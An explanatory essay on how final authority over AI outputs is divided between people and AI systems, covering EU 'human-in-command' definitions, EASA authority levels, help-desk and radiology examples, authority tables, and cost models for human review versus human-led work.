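# Human-in-command oversight: how judgement is divided between people and AI systems

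## What human-in-command means

Human-in-command means that people hold final authority over an AI system. Suppose a customer writes to a machinery firm because a pump keeps shutting down. An AI system reads the message, searches the manuals and drafts a complete reply, but a support engineer must read and approve it before the firm sends it.

The engineer has authority over that one reply. Someone else at the firm decided to have an AI system draft replies, chose which questions it may handle, and can withdraw it if the drafts are poor. Both people hold decision authority, which is the recognised power to settle a question. Supplying information or drafting an answer is not decision authority, so the AI system has none, however much of the writing it does.

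Writers use "human-in-command" to mean two things, and readers often have to infer which from the examples. The first, command over use, is the power to decide whether, when and how people use an AI system, how much discretion they keep while using it, and when to stop it. The second, case approval, is a rule that no AI proposal takes effect until a person has reviewed and approved it.

### Command over use

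In EU policy, "human-in-command" first referred to human command over how AI is used. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body that represents organised civil society, adopted its first opinion on AI, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 31 May 2017. The Committee wrote the opinion on its own initiative and passed it by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the Workers' Group, was the rapporteur, responsible for the text.

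*Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the opinion as published in the Polish edition of the EU's Official Journal, uses "human-in-command" in more than one way, none of which requires a person to approve every output. The Committee recommended a human-in-command approach in which machines remain machines and people can keep control of them at all times. It repeated this in a passage on superintelligence, just after mentioning proposals for an emergency off switch. In the passages on work, the phrase means that an employee who works alongside an AI system should keep enough autonomy and control in the job. The Committee also wanted to establish which decisions may be left to AI, which may not, and when a person should intervene.

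In the press release on the opinion, also headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller argued that people should command "if, when and how AI is used", including whether we want AI to perform certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions. The people in command here are a whole society and its institutions. A year later, *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* (Solal, 2018) reported that she tied the idea to risk. Where the risk is high, a person should decide, perhaps with a machine's help. Elsewhere a machine may decide, provided that a human being can explain its reasons, which for Muller meant that a human was still "in command" of the decision.

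The expert group that the European Commission set up in June 2018 gave the phrase its most precise definition. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes how 52 experts published a draft in December 2018, took in comments from over 500 contributors, and issued the final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. The Guidelines are voluntary. They name three ways to arrange human oversight, which Pratesi and Siebert, in *Human Agency and Oversight*, set out in a summary adapted from the original:

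- Human in the loop: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. In many cases, the Guidelines add, this is neither possible nor desirable.
- Human on the loop: a person can intervene during the system's design cycle and can monitor its operation.
- Human in command: a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. That can include deciding not to use the system, setting how much discretion people keep, or making sure that they can override it.

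An override is a person's decision to change, reject or reverse an AI output. Under the Guidelines, people may need to be able to override outputs. This ability does not oblige anyone to look at each case, so the 2019 definition does not require a person to approve every output.

The Committee's influence on this wording is hard to establish. Muller's "if, when and how" is close to the experts' "when and how", and the EESC repeated its call for human command in a position paper of January 2019, while the experts were still revising their draft. In *AI in Europe*, a release on its opinions of September 2021, the Committee credited its own 2017 opinion with many of the defining elements of the Commission's later AI strategy. But Smuha, who coordinated the expert group, names a statement by another advisory body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, as the first theoretical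 input to the drafting.

The Committee kept using the phrase in its own sense. Its reply to the Commission's communication on the Guidelines, *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), added that people must stay free to decide differently from an AI system and that workers need training to stop one in an emergency. It also warned that oversight might not be enough to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. *Regulation on artificial intelligence*, the Committee's opinion on the draft EU AI Act, invoked human command to argue that certain decisions should remain with humans. Employers have since taken up the phrase too. The EESC quotes Isabel Yglesias Julià, of its Employers' Group, appealing to the "human-in-command principle" while presenting a counter-opinion to the Committee's opinion on pro-worker AI. Workers' and employers' representatives can both endorse the phrase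 because it leaves much open about which humans are in command.

More recent writing still includes command over use, but seldom on its own. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, define human-in-command as governance-level accountability in which people hold ultimate authority over a system's objectives. They rate each use of AI by how much its output influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision would do, and they reserve human command for uses that score high on both. In their example of a bank's loan approval model, a loan officer or risk manager reviews the model's recommendations, allows for circumstances such as a recent change of job, and approves or overrides them. The same person "controls when and how AI is deployed" and can pause the model if they find systematic bias.

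That officer has two jobs, case approval (deciding one applicant's loan) and command over use (pausing the model for every applicant), and a bank could easily give them to different people. In Kandikatla and Radeljić's middle tier, human in the loop, a person also validates or approves outputs before anyone acts on them, so reviewing single cases cannot distinguish their top tier from the middle one. In the loan example, the distinguishing feature is the officer's control over deployment.

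### Case approval

Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, use "human-in-command" to mean that a person approves each case. It is one of their six modes of working with AI in technical support. The AI system takes in the request, gathers data and formulates a solution. It must then hand the case to a person, who reviews and approves the proposal before anything reaches the customer. The same person communicates the solution and closes the case.

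Wulf and colleagues give the example of a feature in Salesforce's customer-service software that drafts replies from the conversation or the company's knowledge base. Staff can send a draft "with one click" or edit it first. Wulf and colleagues conclude that this design places the human firmly in command, though a single click satisfies the rule whether or not the person has read the draft. They worked from product pages, technical documentation, promotional videos and similar public material collected in April and May 2025. Their evidence therefore concerns how vendors meant the work to run and includes no observations of people reviewing drafts.

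What Wulf and colleagues call human-in-command is close to what the 2019 Guidelines call human in the loop. They keep "in the loop" for something narrower, an AI system that works alone and hands a case to a person when it is uncertain. In one of their examples a support chatbot transfers the conversation when its confidence about what the user wants falls below a threshold, typically around 60 per cent. The three vocabularies line up badly:

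| Term | 2019 Guidelines | Wulf and colleagues | Kandikatla and Radeljić |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A person can intervene in every decision cycle | The AI system hands over cases when it is uncertain | A person validates or approves outputs before anyone acts on them |
| On the loop | A person can intervene in the design and monitors operation | The AI system does all the work; a supervisor watches and may step in | The AI system runs by itself; a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong |
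| In command | A person oversees the whole system and decides when and how to use it | A person must approve every proposal | A person has ultimate authority over the system and, in the examples, also decides each case |

The term "in the loop" is confusing partly because it comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses are used as training data. In its broad sense, the term means only that a person takes part in individual decisions. A supplier who promises "a human in the loop" may mean that someone approves every reply, or that someone sees only the few replies that the software rated as low-confidence. This is a large difference for a buyer, who cannot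 tell from the label which one the supplier means.

### How the two fit together

The person with command over use decides which outputs need approval case by case. The head of service at the machinery firm might decide that answers about delivery dates can be sent without review, that an engineer must approve anything about electrical safety, and that the AI system must not draft answers about recalled models. The engineers then approve or reject replies within those limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends similar layers of oversight. People "over the loop" set objectives and review aggregate results, others monitor the system as it runs, and someone approves individual decisions only when they exceed a certain value or affect a vulnerable person.

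A hospital example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) assigns these powers to named posts. A radiologist who judges an AI output inaccurate overrides it and changes the report. A governance committee can limit the AI system to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. Information also passes between the two levels. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns in the system's errors that a radiologist reading one scan at a time would be poorly placed to see. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly divides human authority into the power to set a system's goals and the final say over crucial choices. For the second, it requires that when a physician disputes the system's conclusion, the revised result takes effect. A doctor has no authority if the software accepts a correction but carries on with the original answer.

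An organisation can have command over how an AI system is used without approving each case, or the reverse. The military model in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) is an example of the first. A commander issues mission orders that state the purpose of an operation and limit what an uncrewed ground vehicle may pursue. The vehicle then handles local execution without the commander's continuous intervention. The same separation matters for an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over several steps, because a person can rarely approve each step. The drawback, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes for review at the aggregate level, is that people notice harm to individuals late.

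In the opposite case, the machinery firm rents its help-desk software, and the supplier adds AI drafting in a routine update. Company rules already require an engineer to approve every outgoing message, so case approval is complete from the first day. The engineers can correct bad drafts one by one, but nobody at the firm chose the drafting tool or can restrict it to simple questions, and the contract offers no way to switch it off.

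### The person's part in a single case

Case approval does not determine how much of the thinking the person does. When the person leads, they form the answer and may consult the AI system along the way. When the person reviews, the AI system forms a complete answer and the person accepts, changes or rejects it. Wulf and colleagues summarise earlier research that describes two similar patterns, in which either the AI system advises and a person performs the task, or the AI system performs the task and a person validates the result.

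A person can easily move from leading to reviewing without noticing. Wulf and colleagues' most human-led mode is the Human-Augmented Model (HAM), in which an engineer runs the whole conversation and the AI system only supplies information. One of their examples is a Microsoft feature that drafts a chat reply for the engineer to check, edit and send. The engineer still leads the conversation, but is reviewing the AI system's work for that message. It makes more sense to ask who leads each decision than who leads the whole job.

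Sometimes the person who approves an AI system's output also decides what reaches the people the system affects. A nurse does this when she reads an AI-drafted answer to a patient's question, drops half of it and explains the rest in her own words. The phrase "human as mediator" simply describes this role. It has no settled source and is unrelated to the abbreviation HAM.

Anyone who reviews a machine's output is prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output too much, including when it is wrong. The EU AI Act requires overseers to be able to guard against this bias. Experts are prone to it too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

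Automation bias is also behind a disagreement about whether approving cases counts as oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a distinction by the researchers Baum and Laux. A person in the loop is part of the process, which produces no output without them, whereas a person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. On this account, oversight proper happens on the loop, and an approver is a gate. A gate that people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all". Wulf and colleagues, by contrast, think the mandatory gate is what puts a person in command. Baum and Laux have the stronger argument where approval has become a habit. But an engineer who would stop a dangerous instruction is correcting the process from inside it, and it seems odd to deny that this is oversight because the software also required their approval.

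A firm can measure which kind of approver it has. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer detects and corrects, and the false correction rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. If 10 drafts in 100 are wrong and the engineer fixes 6 of them, the catch rate is 60 per cent. If the engineer also makes 9 of the 90 correct drafts wrong, the false correction rate is 10 per cent, and customers receive 13 wrong replies instead of the 10 they would have received without review.

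## Dividing a task into decisions and assigning each one

A catch rate applies to one reviewer making one kind of decision, so before measuring its reviewers, a firm must know which decisions they make. "An engineer approves the reply" is too coarse a description, because the reply about the pump contains a diagnosis, a recommended repair and perhaps an assurance that the customer can restart the pump in the meantime. An engineer may be able to check the diagnosis from the fault codes but have no way to check the assurance.

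The procedure for working out who decides what has five steps:

1. List the decisions in the task, including those that software or habit settles without anyone noticing.
2. For each decision, record who proposes an answer.
3. Record who decides, meaning whose answer takes effect.
4. Record who can stop or reverse the decision, and until when.
5. Record what triggers the person's involvement. It might be every case, a fixed step in the process, a warning from the software or the person's own initiative.

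In the pump case, the head of service decided in advance which topics the AI system may draft answers on. For every message, the AI system proposes a diagnosis and the engineer decides what is wrong with the pump. Whether the customer may restart the pump is a separate decision because a wrong answer could injure someone, and the firm may want a safety specialist to make it. A technician's visit costs money, so a service manager may need to approve it. The last decision is whether to close the case, and if the software closes it after seven days without a message, nobody has decided that the pump works again.

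The list of decisions need not include every sentence of the reply. A decision is worth splitting when different people should answer its parts, or when one part could be wrong while the other is right. Two posts in the same "who decides" cell are a warning sign. In a hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, writing down the roles exposed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers.

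### Gathering, analysing, choosing and acting

An older model from research on automation helps with the first step, making the list. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, summarises it in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). In 2000 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that the stages in which people process information have counterparts in the functions that a machine can take over. There are four:

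- Information acquisition is sensing and registering data. For the pump, this means collecting the fault codes, the service history and the relevant manual pages.
- Information analysis is holding that material in memory and drawing inferences from it, for instance that a seal is overheating.
- Decision-making is selecting among alternatives, such as replacing the seal or running the pump at a lower load.
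- Action implementation is carrying out the choice: sending the reply or ordering the seal.

A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The machinery firm could fully automate information gathering and automate most of the analysis, leave the choice of repair to an engineer, and let software order the part once the engineer has chosen. Calling that arrangement "half automated" would hide its most important feature, that an engineer still chooses the repair.

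AI drafting makes the four functions harder to tell apart. A finished reply includes the recommended repair but may not mention the alternatives the AI system passed over or the manual page its search missed. The engineer who approves the reply accepts the system's information gathering and analysis along with its choice of repair. Listing the functions separately at least shows what the approval covers.

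### EASA's levels of authority

EASA classifies AI systems by adding a scale of authority to this model. It defines authority as the ability to decide "without the need for approval from the other member", where the two members are the end user, such as a pilot, and the AI system. This is close to decision authority as defined earlier, except that an AI system can have it.

| Level | What the AI system does | End user's authority | Example |
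|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not applicable | Processing sensor data in the background |
| 1A | Supports gathering and analysis | Full | Sorting incoming information for a pilot |
| 1B | Supports decision-making | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency, which the user confirms or changes |
| 2A | Decides or acts automatically, under the user's direction | Full | Landing automatically, while the pilot can still abort |
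| 2B | Decides and acts with relative independence, under supervision | Partial | Sharing tasks with a single pilot as a virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority, within safeguards | Limited, after an alert | Flying a fleet of drones, any of which an operator can ground |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | No end user takes part |

Levels 1A to 3B come from Issue 02, which gives detailed guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. Level 0 appears in a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June, extending the guidance to Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. In the September paper, EASA still called it a proposed issue.

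mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) covers the opening chapters of the proposal and describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate technical system does the monitoring in place of a person. An authority table for delegated oversight would list a machine in the "who can stop it" column, at least during flight.

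None of these concept papers is binding. NPA 2025-07, a rulemaking proposal from November 2025, would set EASA's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. It too classifies systems by their level of authority, and also by their effect on safety, according to the agency's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The trade outlet Aviacionaldia reported in *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) that the proposal prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules of each branch of aviation.

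Case approval fits best at EASA's Level 1B, where the user confirms or changes a suggested radio frequency, much as the support engineer does with a drafted reply. At Level 2A, the AI system may proceed with a landing without waiting for approval. EASA still rates the pilot's authority as full, because the pilot can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. A pilot can therefore have full authority over a decision without having approved it. An authority table avoids this confusion by listing "who decides" and "who can stop it" in separate columns.

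Level 2A also covers systems that carry out a choice the person has made, such as configuring an aircraft for its approach. If software also ordered a seal and booked a technician when the engineer approved a reply, the arrangement would start to resemble Level 2A. The boundary between Levels 1 and 2A is unclear because Issue 02 also allows some automatic action at Level 1. When in doubt, Issue 02 tells applicants to assume the higher level.

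Each system gets one fixed level, the highest that any of its functions reaches. The level helps to determine how much evidence a developer must supply, but a pilot could not use it to find out who is deciding at a given moment. EASA also warns applicants against dividing a system into small functions when classifying it, because a minor function that no user is meant to supervise could raise the whole system's level. In the same document, EASA still asks applicants to divide the work itself by listing each user's high-level tasks, breaking them down as far as necessary and describing who does what, including when the AI system performs badly. A table for a hospital or a help desk should cover that situation too.

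The table's entry on review also affects how much proof people will demand that the tool works. In its September paper, EASA suggests that organisations may not need to qualify an AI tool (formally establish that it is fit for use) if its outputs are fully and independently verified. A firm that writes "engineer reviews" when the engineer only clicks to approve could therefore skip qualification even though nobody has properly checked the outputs.

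### Six ways to divide a support case

Wulf and colleagues describe a similar scale for technical support. They divide a support case into six stages: understanding the request, gathering data, formulating a solution, approving it, communicating it to the customer and closing the case. They then define six modes that assign these stages differently between the person and the AI system and, more usefully, specify what triggers the person's involvement.

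| Mode | The AI system's part | The person's part | What brings the person in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-Augmented Model | Supplies information and suggestions | Every stage | The person runs the case from the start |
| Human-in-command | Understands the request, gathers data, formulates a solution | Approves, communicates, closes the case | Every proposal |
| Human-in-the-process | Most of the workflow | One or more fixed tasks | A set step at which the workflow halts |
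| Human-in-the-loop | Every stage, if its confidence is high | The whole case, if confidence is low | A score below a threshold |
| Human-on-the-loop | Every stage | Watches and may step in at any stage | The supervisor's own judgement |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Every stage, often including noticing that something needs doing | None | Nothing |

The vendors' public material behind these modes covers three platforms, from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, although Wulf and colleagues mention four elsewhere in their paper. One of the cases is a composite. For each activity, the researchers asked who was responsible and what caused the task to go to a person or to the AI system. They did not measure outcomes such as error rates or handling times, which they leave to future research. The modes are a useful vocabulary, but the study gives no evidence that one catches more mistakes than another.

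Assistance and case approval are hard to separate. Wulf and colleagues write that in the Human-Augmented Model, the AI system does not draft full responses. But their example of this model, Microsoft's Copilot for customer service, includes the drafting feature described earlier. Salesforce's drafted replies, their example of human-in-command, work in nearly the same way.

The Microsoft engineer is already running a live conversation, and the feature may draft only one message in it, whereas in the Salesforce workflow the AI system has taken the case as far as a complete solution. But a wrong torque setting in either draft reaches the customer if the engineer misses it. For that message, both tools belong in the same row of an authority table, where the AI system proposes and the engineer decides. Copilot's summaries and suggested questions belong in other rows, where the engineer forms the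 answer.

The boundary between human-in-command and human-in-the-process has a similar weakness. In the ServiceNow composite, an AI system monitors industrial machinery, detects an anomaly and opens a high-priority incident. The workflow then halts until a service manager approves a technician's visit, after which the AI system arranges scheduling and logistics. Wulf and colleagues distinguish this from a proposal awaiting sign-off because the manager performs a planned step. But approving a visit sounds very much like a sign-off. The "who proposes" column separates the two cases more clearly. If the AI system recommends the visit, the manager is reviewing a proposal. If it only reports the anomaly and the manager has to work out whether a visit is worth the cost, the manager leads.

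The triggers differ in how much they depend on the AI system. A rule that every reply needs approval applies equally to good and bad drafts. In human-in-the-loop mode, a person sees the case only if the software's confidence is low, so a mistake made with high confidence reaches the customer without review.

Such a score can be narrow. In ServiceNow's support chatbot, mentioned earlier, it covers only the software's interpretation of the request. A technician's report of "a loud grinding noise" will probably score below the threshold and go to an expert. A question about the correct oil pressure may score well above it because the question is easy to interpret, even if the pressure in the answer is wrong. The transfer also happens only if a human agent is available. An authority table that includes this trigger should therefore state what the score measures and what happens at night when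 nobody is on shift.

### Doing the task and overseeing it

Most of these modes concern who handles a single case and leave out the people who look for patterns across cases or who can withdraw the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes them by distinguishing a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, anyone who does the work with it, and the organisation's rules for the work. The oversight layer contains the people assigned to monitor the task layer and intervene to reduce the risk of harm, along with their tools and their own rules.

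Oversight can have at least three layers of its own:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. A radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the AI system, the task or the organisation. A system designer notices that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

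People in each layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding whether to act, and intervening. If they lack the power to fix a problem, they can pass it to another layer. In the hiring example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews. The hiring manager can ignore the score for one applicant whose recording has poor sound. A technician who sees scores shifting for a whole group of applicants can stop the scoring altogether.

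The layers describe roles, and one person can have several. A radiologist who uses an AI system to read scans belongs to the task layer, but also performs real-time oversight when overriding an inaccurate output. This softens the view of Baum and Laux, who both co-wrote the framework, that oversight proper takes place outside the process. It also means that an organisation has to identify its overseers by what each person may do about a given decision rather than by job title, which is why the framework's template has fields for the authority of both the people doing the task and the people overseeing them.

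The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, law and other fields. Teams of co-authors tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The trials showed that people who know a field can fill in the template and find gaps as they do. The trials did not test whether organisations that use the template prevent more harm.

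### A head CT scan, decision by decision

The framework's main example is an AI system that checks CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. It highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of a bleed. Radiologists or emergency clinicians review its flags, interpret the images and make urgent treatment decisions. The risks are missed bleeds, late diagnoses and unnecessary treatment.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* names many of the posts involved but does not assign every power. In the table below, a dagger (†) marks an assumption that a real hospital would have to confirm or replace.

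| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can stop or reverse it | What triggers the person's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this scan show a bleed? | AI system, with marked regions and a score | Radiologist | Senior radiologist, after an audit† | Every scan, flagged or not† |
| What does the report say? | AI system, with a generated report | Radiologist | Senior radiologist, by issuing a correction† | Every report† |
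| Does the patient need urgent treatment? | Radiologist, through the report† | Emergency clinician | Senior clinician on duty† | A reported bleed or a worsening patient† |
| Do the errors form a pattern? | Radiologists and a performance dashboard† | Clinical safety officer | Governance committee† | A scheduled review or a radiologist's warning† |
| Which patients may staff use the AI system for? | Clinical safety officer† | Radiology governance committee | Clinical lead, by suspending use† | A pattern of errors† |
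| Should the hospital suspend the AI system? | Any radiologist or the safety officer† | Clinical lead | Governance committee† | A serious error or a pattern of errors† |
| Must someone retrain the model? | System designer, from signs of drift† | Compliance officer | Hospital management† | Patient reports |

The first three rows are decisions about an individual patient's care. A radiologist who corrects the AI system's answer in the first two is also carrying out real-time oversight. The next three rows are mostly systemic oversight, and the last is compliance oversight. Case approval covers the first two rows and command over use covers the fifth and sixth, so a hospital that has arranged only for radiologists to sign reports has assigned fewer than half of the decisions in the table.

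The most important cell is probably the trigger in the first row. If the hospital changed it from "every scan, flagged or not" to "every scan that the AI system flags", the radiologist would keep full authority over the flagged scans, but nobody would look at the others in time to catch a bleed that the AI system had missed. Missed bleeds are the first risk that the example lists, and the radiologist's authority to override the AI system doesn't reduce that risk if the system's output determines which scans the radiologist reviews.

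The row on suspension lets only the clinical lead suspend the AI system, and the lead may be off duty when it fails. If the system misreads five scans on a Saturday night, the radiologist on duty can correct them but can't suspend it. The hospital could name a deputy for each shift, or let any radiologist suspend the system until the lead has reviewed the suspension. The hospital should also decide who may restart the system, because the person who suspended it may be under pressure to restart it quickly.

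The audit also needs a second person, because senior radiologists often read scans themselves, and one who audits last week's decisions may come across their own. The table can keep "senior radiologist" in both roles, provided that a colleague audits the scans that person read.

Finally, the hospital needs a row for work without the AI system. If staff have come to read scans in the order of its scores, they lose their method of finding the urgent ones when it is suspended. Someone has to decide the reading order until the system returns, and the radiologists on duty need to know who that is before the suspension starts.

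## When the person should lead and when review is enough

An authority table shows who decides, but not how that person reaches an answer. A radiologist can read a head scan before looking at the regions the software marked, or look at the marks first and judge whether they are right. The table is the same in both cases, but the number of missed bleeds may differ.

### Four conditions

Wulf and colleagues give four conditions for choosing among their six modes:

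- Task complexity and novelty. Full automation suits simple, repetitive work, such as ordering a part when a sensor reading passes a limit. Case approval suits complex work in which the AI system can attempt a solution but only a person can tell whether it is right. If the task is too new or complex even for that, the person leads and uses the system only for information.
- Risk. Full automation is acceptable only where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. The most dangerous tasks need case approval. Their example is technical instructions for operating a machine.
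- System reliability. Full automation needs accuracy above 95 per cent, as well as operators who trust the system. Where people have little trust in the system's reasoning, they should approve each case.
- The person's workload, fatigue and vigilance. Case approval demands more attention per item than any other mode because the person has to scrutinise every output. It therefore suits short queues.

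Wulf and colleagues do not derive the 95 per cent figure, and no single figure could work for every task. A help desk that sends 1,000 replies a day at that accuracy sends 50 wrong ones. A firm might put up with 50 wrong delivery dates but not with 50 wrong pressure settings.

The conditions on risk and vigilance are hard to meet together. Wulf and colleagues want case approval where errors would be most serious, but they also say it requires the closest attention, which people find hard to sustain. They suggest keeping it for lower-volume queues, where someone can concentrate on each item. This should reduce fatigue, but an engineer with plenty of time can still find a wrong draft convincing.

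A person can also stay in charge of a dangerous answer by writing it. Wulf and colleagues consider this option when they discuss complexity but not when they discuss risk, so they recommend case approval for a familiar but dangerous task, such as restarting a pump after a seal replacement. That is the right choice only if engineers make fewer mistakes when they check restart instructions than when they write them.

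### Tiers of risk

Others assign authority by risk alone. Kandikatla and Radeljić arrange their two ratings, model influence and the consequence of a wrong decision, in a grid with three levels of each. Consequence depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone could detect the error in time. They work through three cases:

| Case | Model influence | Consequence | Risk | Oversight |
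|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan approval | High | High | High | In command |
| Predicting which students will struggle | High | Medium | Medium-high | In the loop |
| Scheduling patients' appointments | Medium | Low | Low-medium | On the loop |

The grid is less decisive than these cases suggest. Three of its nine cells are "medium", and Kandikatla and Radeljić match medium risk both with people approving outputs and with people only monitoring them. The model's influence also depends partly on how people choose to use it. If a loan officer assesses each applicant before seeing the model's recommendation, the model has less influence and the risk falls. The grid is therefore more useful for comparing arrangements than for giving an AI system a permanent rating.

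*Human-controllable AI* has a simpler scale. The AI system decides low-risk matters such as data entry, proposes moderate-risk decisions under mandatory supervision, and acts only as a support tool when the risk is high. Having a person review the AI system's proposal is therefore meant for moderate risk, whereas Wulf and colleagues recommend it for the most dangerous work. Kandikatla and Radeljić take a middle position. They also describe the AI system as strictly a support tool at the highest risk, but the loan officer in their example reviews its recommendations. All three schemes have a person make the final decision when the risk is highest, but they differ on who should produce the first answer.

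The choice should depend on how often each arrangement goes wrong as well as how bad the result would be, so a high risk does not always mean that a person should lead. Kandikatla and Radeljić write that collision avoidance in a self-driving car requires human confirmation or strict human command, but they also warn that human review can delay urgent decisions. A driver who has to confirm an emergency stop may well do so too late.

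### A cost comparison

A short calculation can take both into account. The cost of a case is the person's time plus the expected loss from errors:

Cost of review = r + L[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f]

Cost of leading = w + Lh

Here r is the cost of a person's time to review a draft, and w is the cost of their time to work out the answer unaided. L is the loss from one error. The AI system's error rate is e, the reviewer's catch rate is c, the false correction rate is f, and the person's error rate when leading is h. The square brackets contain the two ways a reviewed answer can be wrong: the AI system made a mistake that the reviewer missed, or the reviewer spoiled a correct draft.

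Suppose the machinery firm's AI system gets 8 per cent of its drafts wrong. Engineers catch 60 per cent of the wrong drafts, introduce errors into 1 per cent of the correct ones, and make mistakes in 3 per cent of the replies they write themselves. Reviewing a draft costs $4 in engineer's time and writing a reply costs $16. These figures are invented for illustration.

Of 1,000 drafts, 80 are wrong. The engineers fix 48 of them, miss 32, and spoil about 9 of the 920 correct drafts. Customers therefore receive about 41 wrong replies, compared with 30 if the engineers had written everything. Review saves $12,000 in time but lets through 11.2 more errors, so having the engineers lead is cheaper once an error costs more than about $1,070 ($12,000 divided by 11.2).

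| Arrangement | Wrong replies per 1,000 | Cost per reply if an error costs $50 | If it costs $500 | If it costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 80 | $4.00 | $40.00 | $400.00 |
| Engineer reviews | 41 | $6.06 | $24.60 | $210.00 |
| Engineer leads | 30 | $17.50 | $31.00 | $166.00 |

The table leaves out the price of the software. On these figures, using the AI system alone is cheapest when an error costs less than about $100. Having a person review its work is cheapest between that and about $1,070, and having the person lead is cheapest above that.

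A high enough catch rate can reverse this order. If engineers caught 80 per cent of the wrong drafts, then in every 1,000 replies they would miss 16 wrong drafts and spoil 9 correct ones. Customers would receive 25 wrong replies, fewer than if the engineers had led. Review would then be faster, more accurate and cheaper than leading, however much an error cost. The turning point is a catch rate of 74 per cent.

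When an error would have very serious consequences, the time saved hardly matters, and the choice between having a person lead and having them review depends almost entirely on which leads to fewer errors. Wulf and colleagues' advice on the highest risks is therefore sound only for a firm whose reviewers catch enough errors. A firm can't know whether the advice suits it until it has measured its reviewers' catch rate, using methods covered in a later section.

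The false correction rate also matters, and 1 per cent may be optimistic. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which draws on an experiment with chest X-rays, mentions cases in which a clinician appeared to override an AI output that matched the experts' labels. The researchers excluded these cases, 4.9 per cent of the total, as erroneous, but a hospital deciding whether clinicians should lead or review would have to count them. If the machinery firm's engineers wrongly changed 5 per cent of the correct drafts, they would spoil 46 and fix 48, so a thousand reviews would produce only two more correct drafts.

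The more reliable the AI system, the fewer correct drafts reviewers can spoil before review does more harm than good. If only 10 drafts in 1,000 were wrong, engineers who catch 60 per cent of the wrong drafts and spoil 1 per cent of the correct ones would fix 6 and spoil about 10. The firm would do better to send the drafts unread and have the engineers look for patterns in the complaints.

The model leaves out a good deal:

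- Errors are unequal. Suppose that 20 of the 80 wrong drafts are dangerous and 60 are merely annoying, and that the engineers catch 4 of the dangerous ones and 44 of the others. The catch rate is still 60 per cent, but 16 dangerous instructions reach customers. The firm should run the calculation separately for each kind of error.
- The rates affect each other. Reviewers may become less watchful as the AI system improves, and engineers who only review may get worse at writing replies themselves. A catch rate from a quiet month may not hold in a busy one.
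- Fairness does not appear at all. If a bank's errors all fall on applicants from one district, the expected loss is the same as if they were spread evenly. Leading isn't automatically fairer, since the person's own errors may fall on the same people.
- Some people value a human decision for its own sake, or have a legal right to one. No value of L captures that.

### When the pair does worse than one of them alone

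*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. The experiments dated from January 2020 to June 2023, so the systems were mostly older than today's generative AI. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's input.

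Vaccaro and colleagues expressed every difference as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. People working with AI systems outperformed people working alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI system alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on which of the two was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI system, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI system outperformed people, the combination was worse than the AI system alone by 0.54. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI system:

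| Task | People alone | AI system alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI system. In the cost model, this would mean that the catch rate rises with the person's skill. Cheap, inexperienced reviewers would then be a poor safeguard, because people who could not have written the answer will probably miss many of the errors in it.

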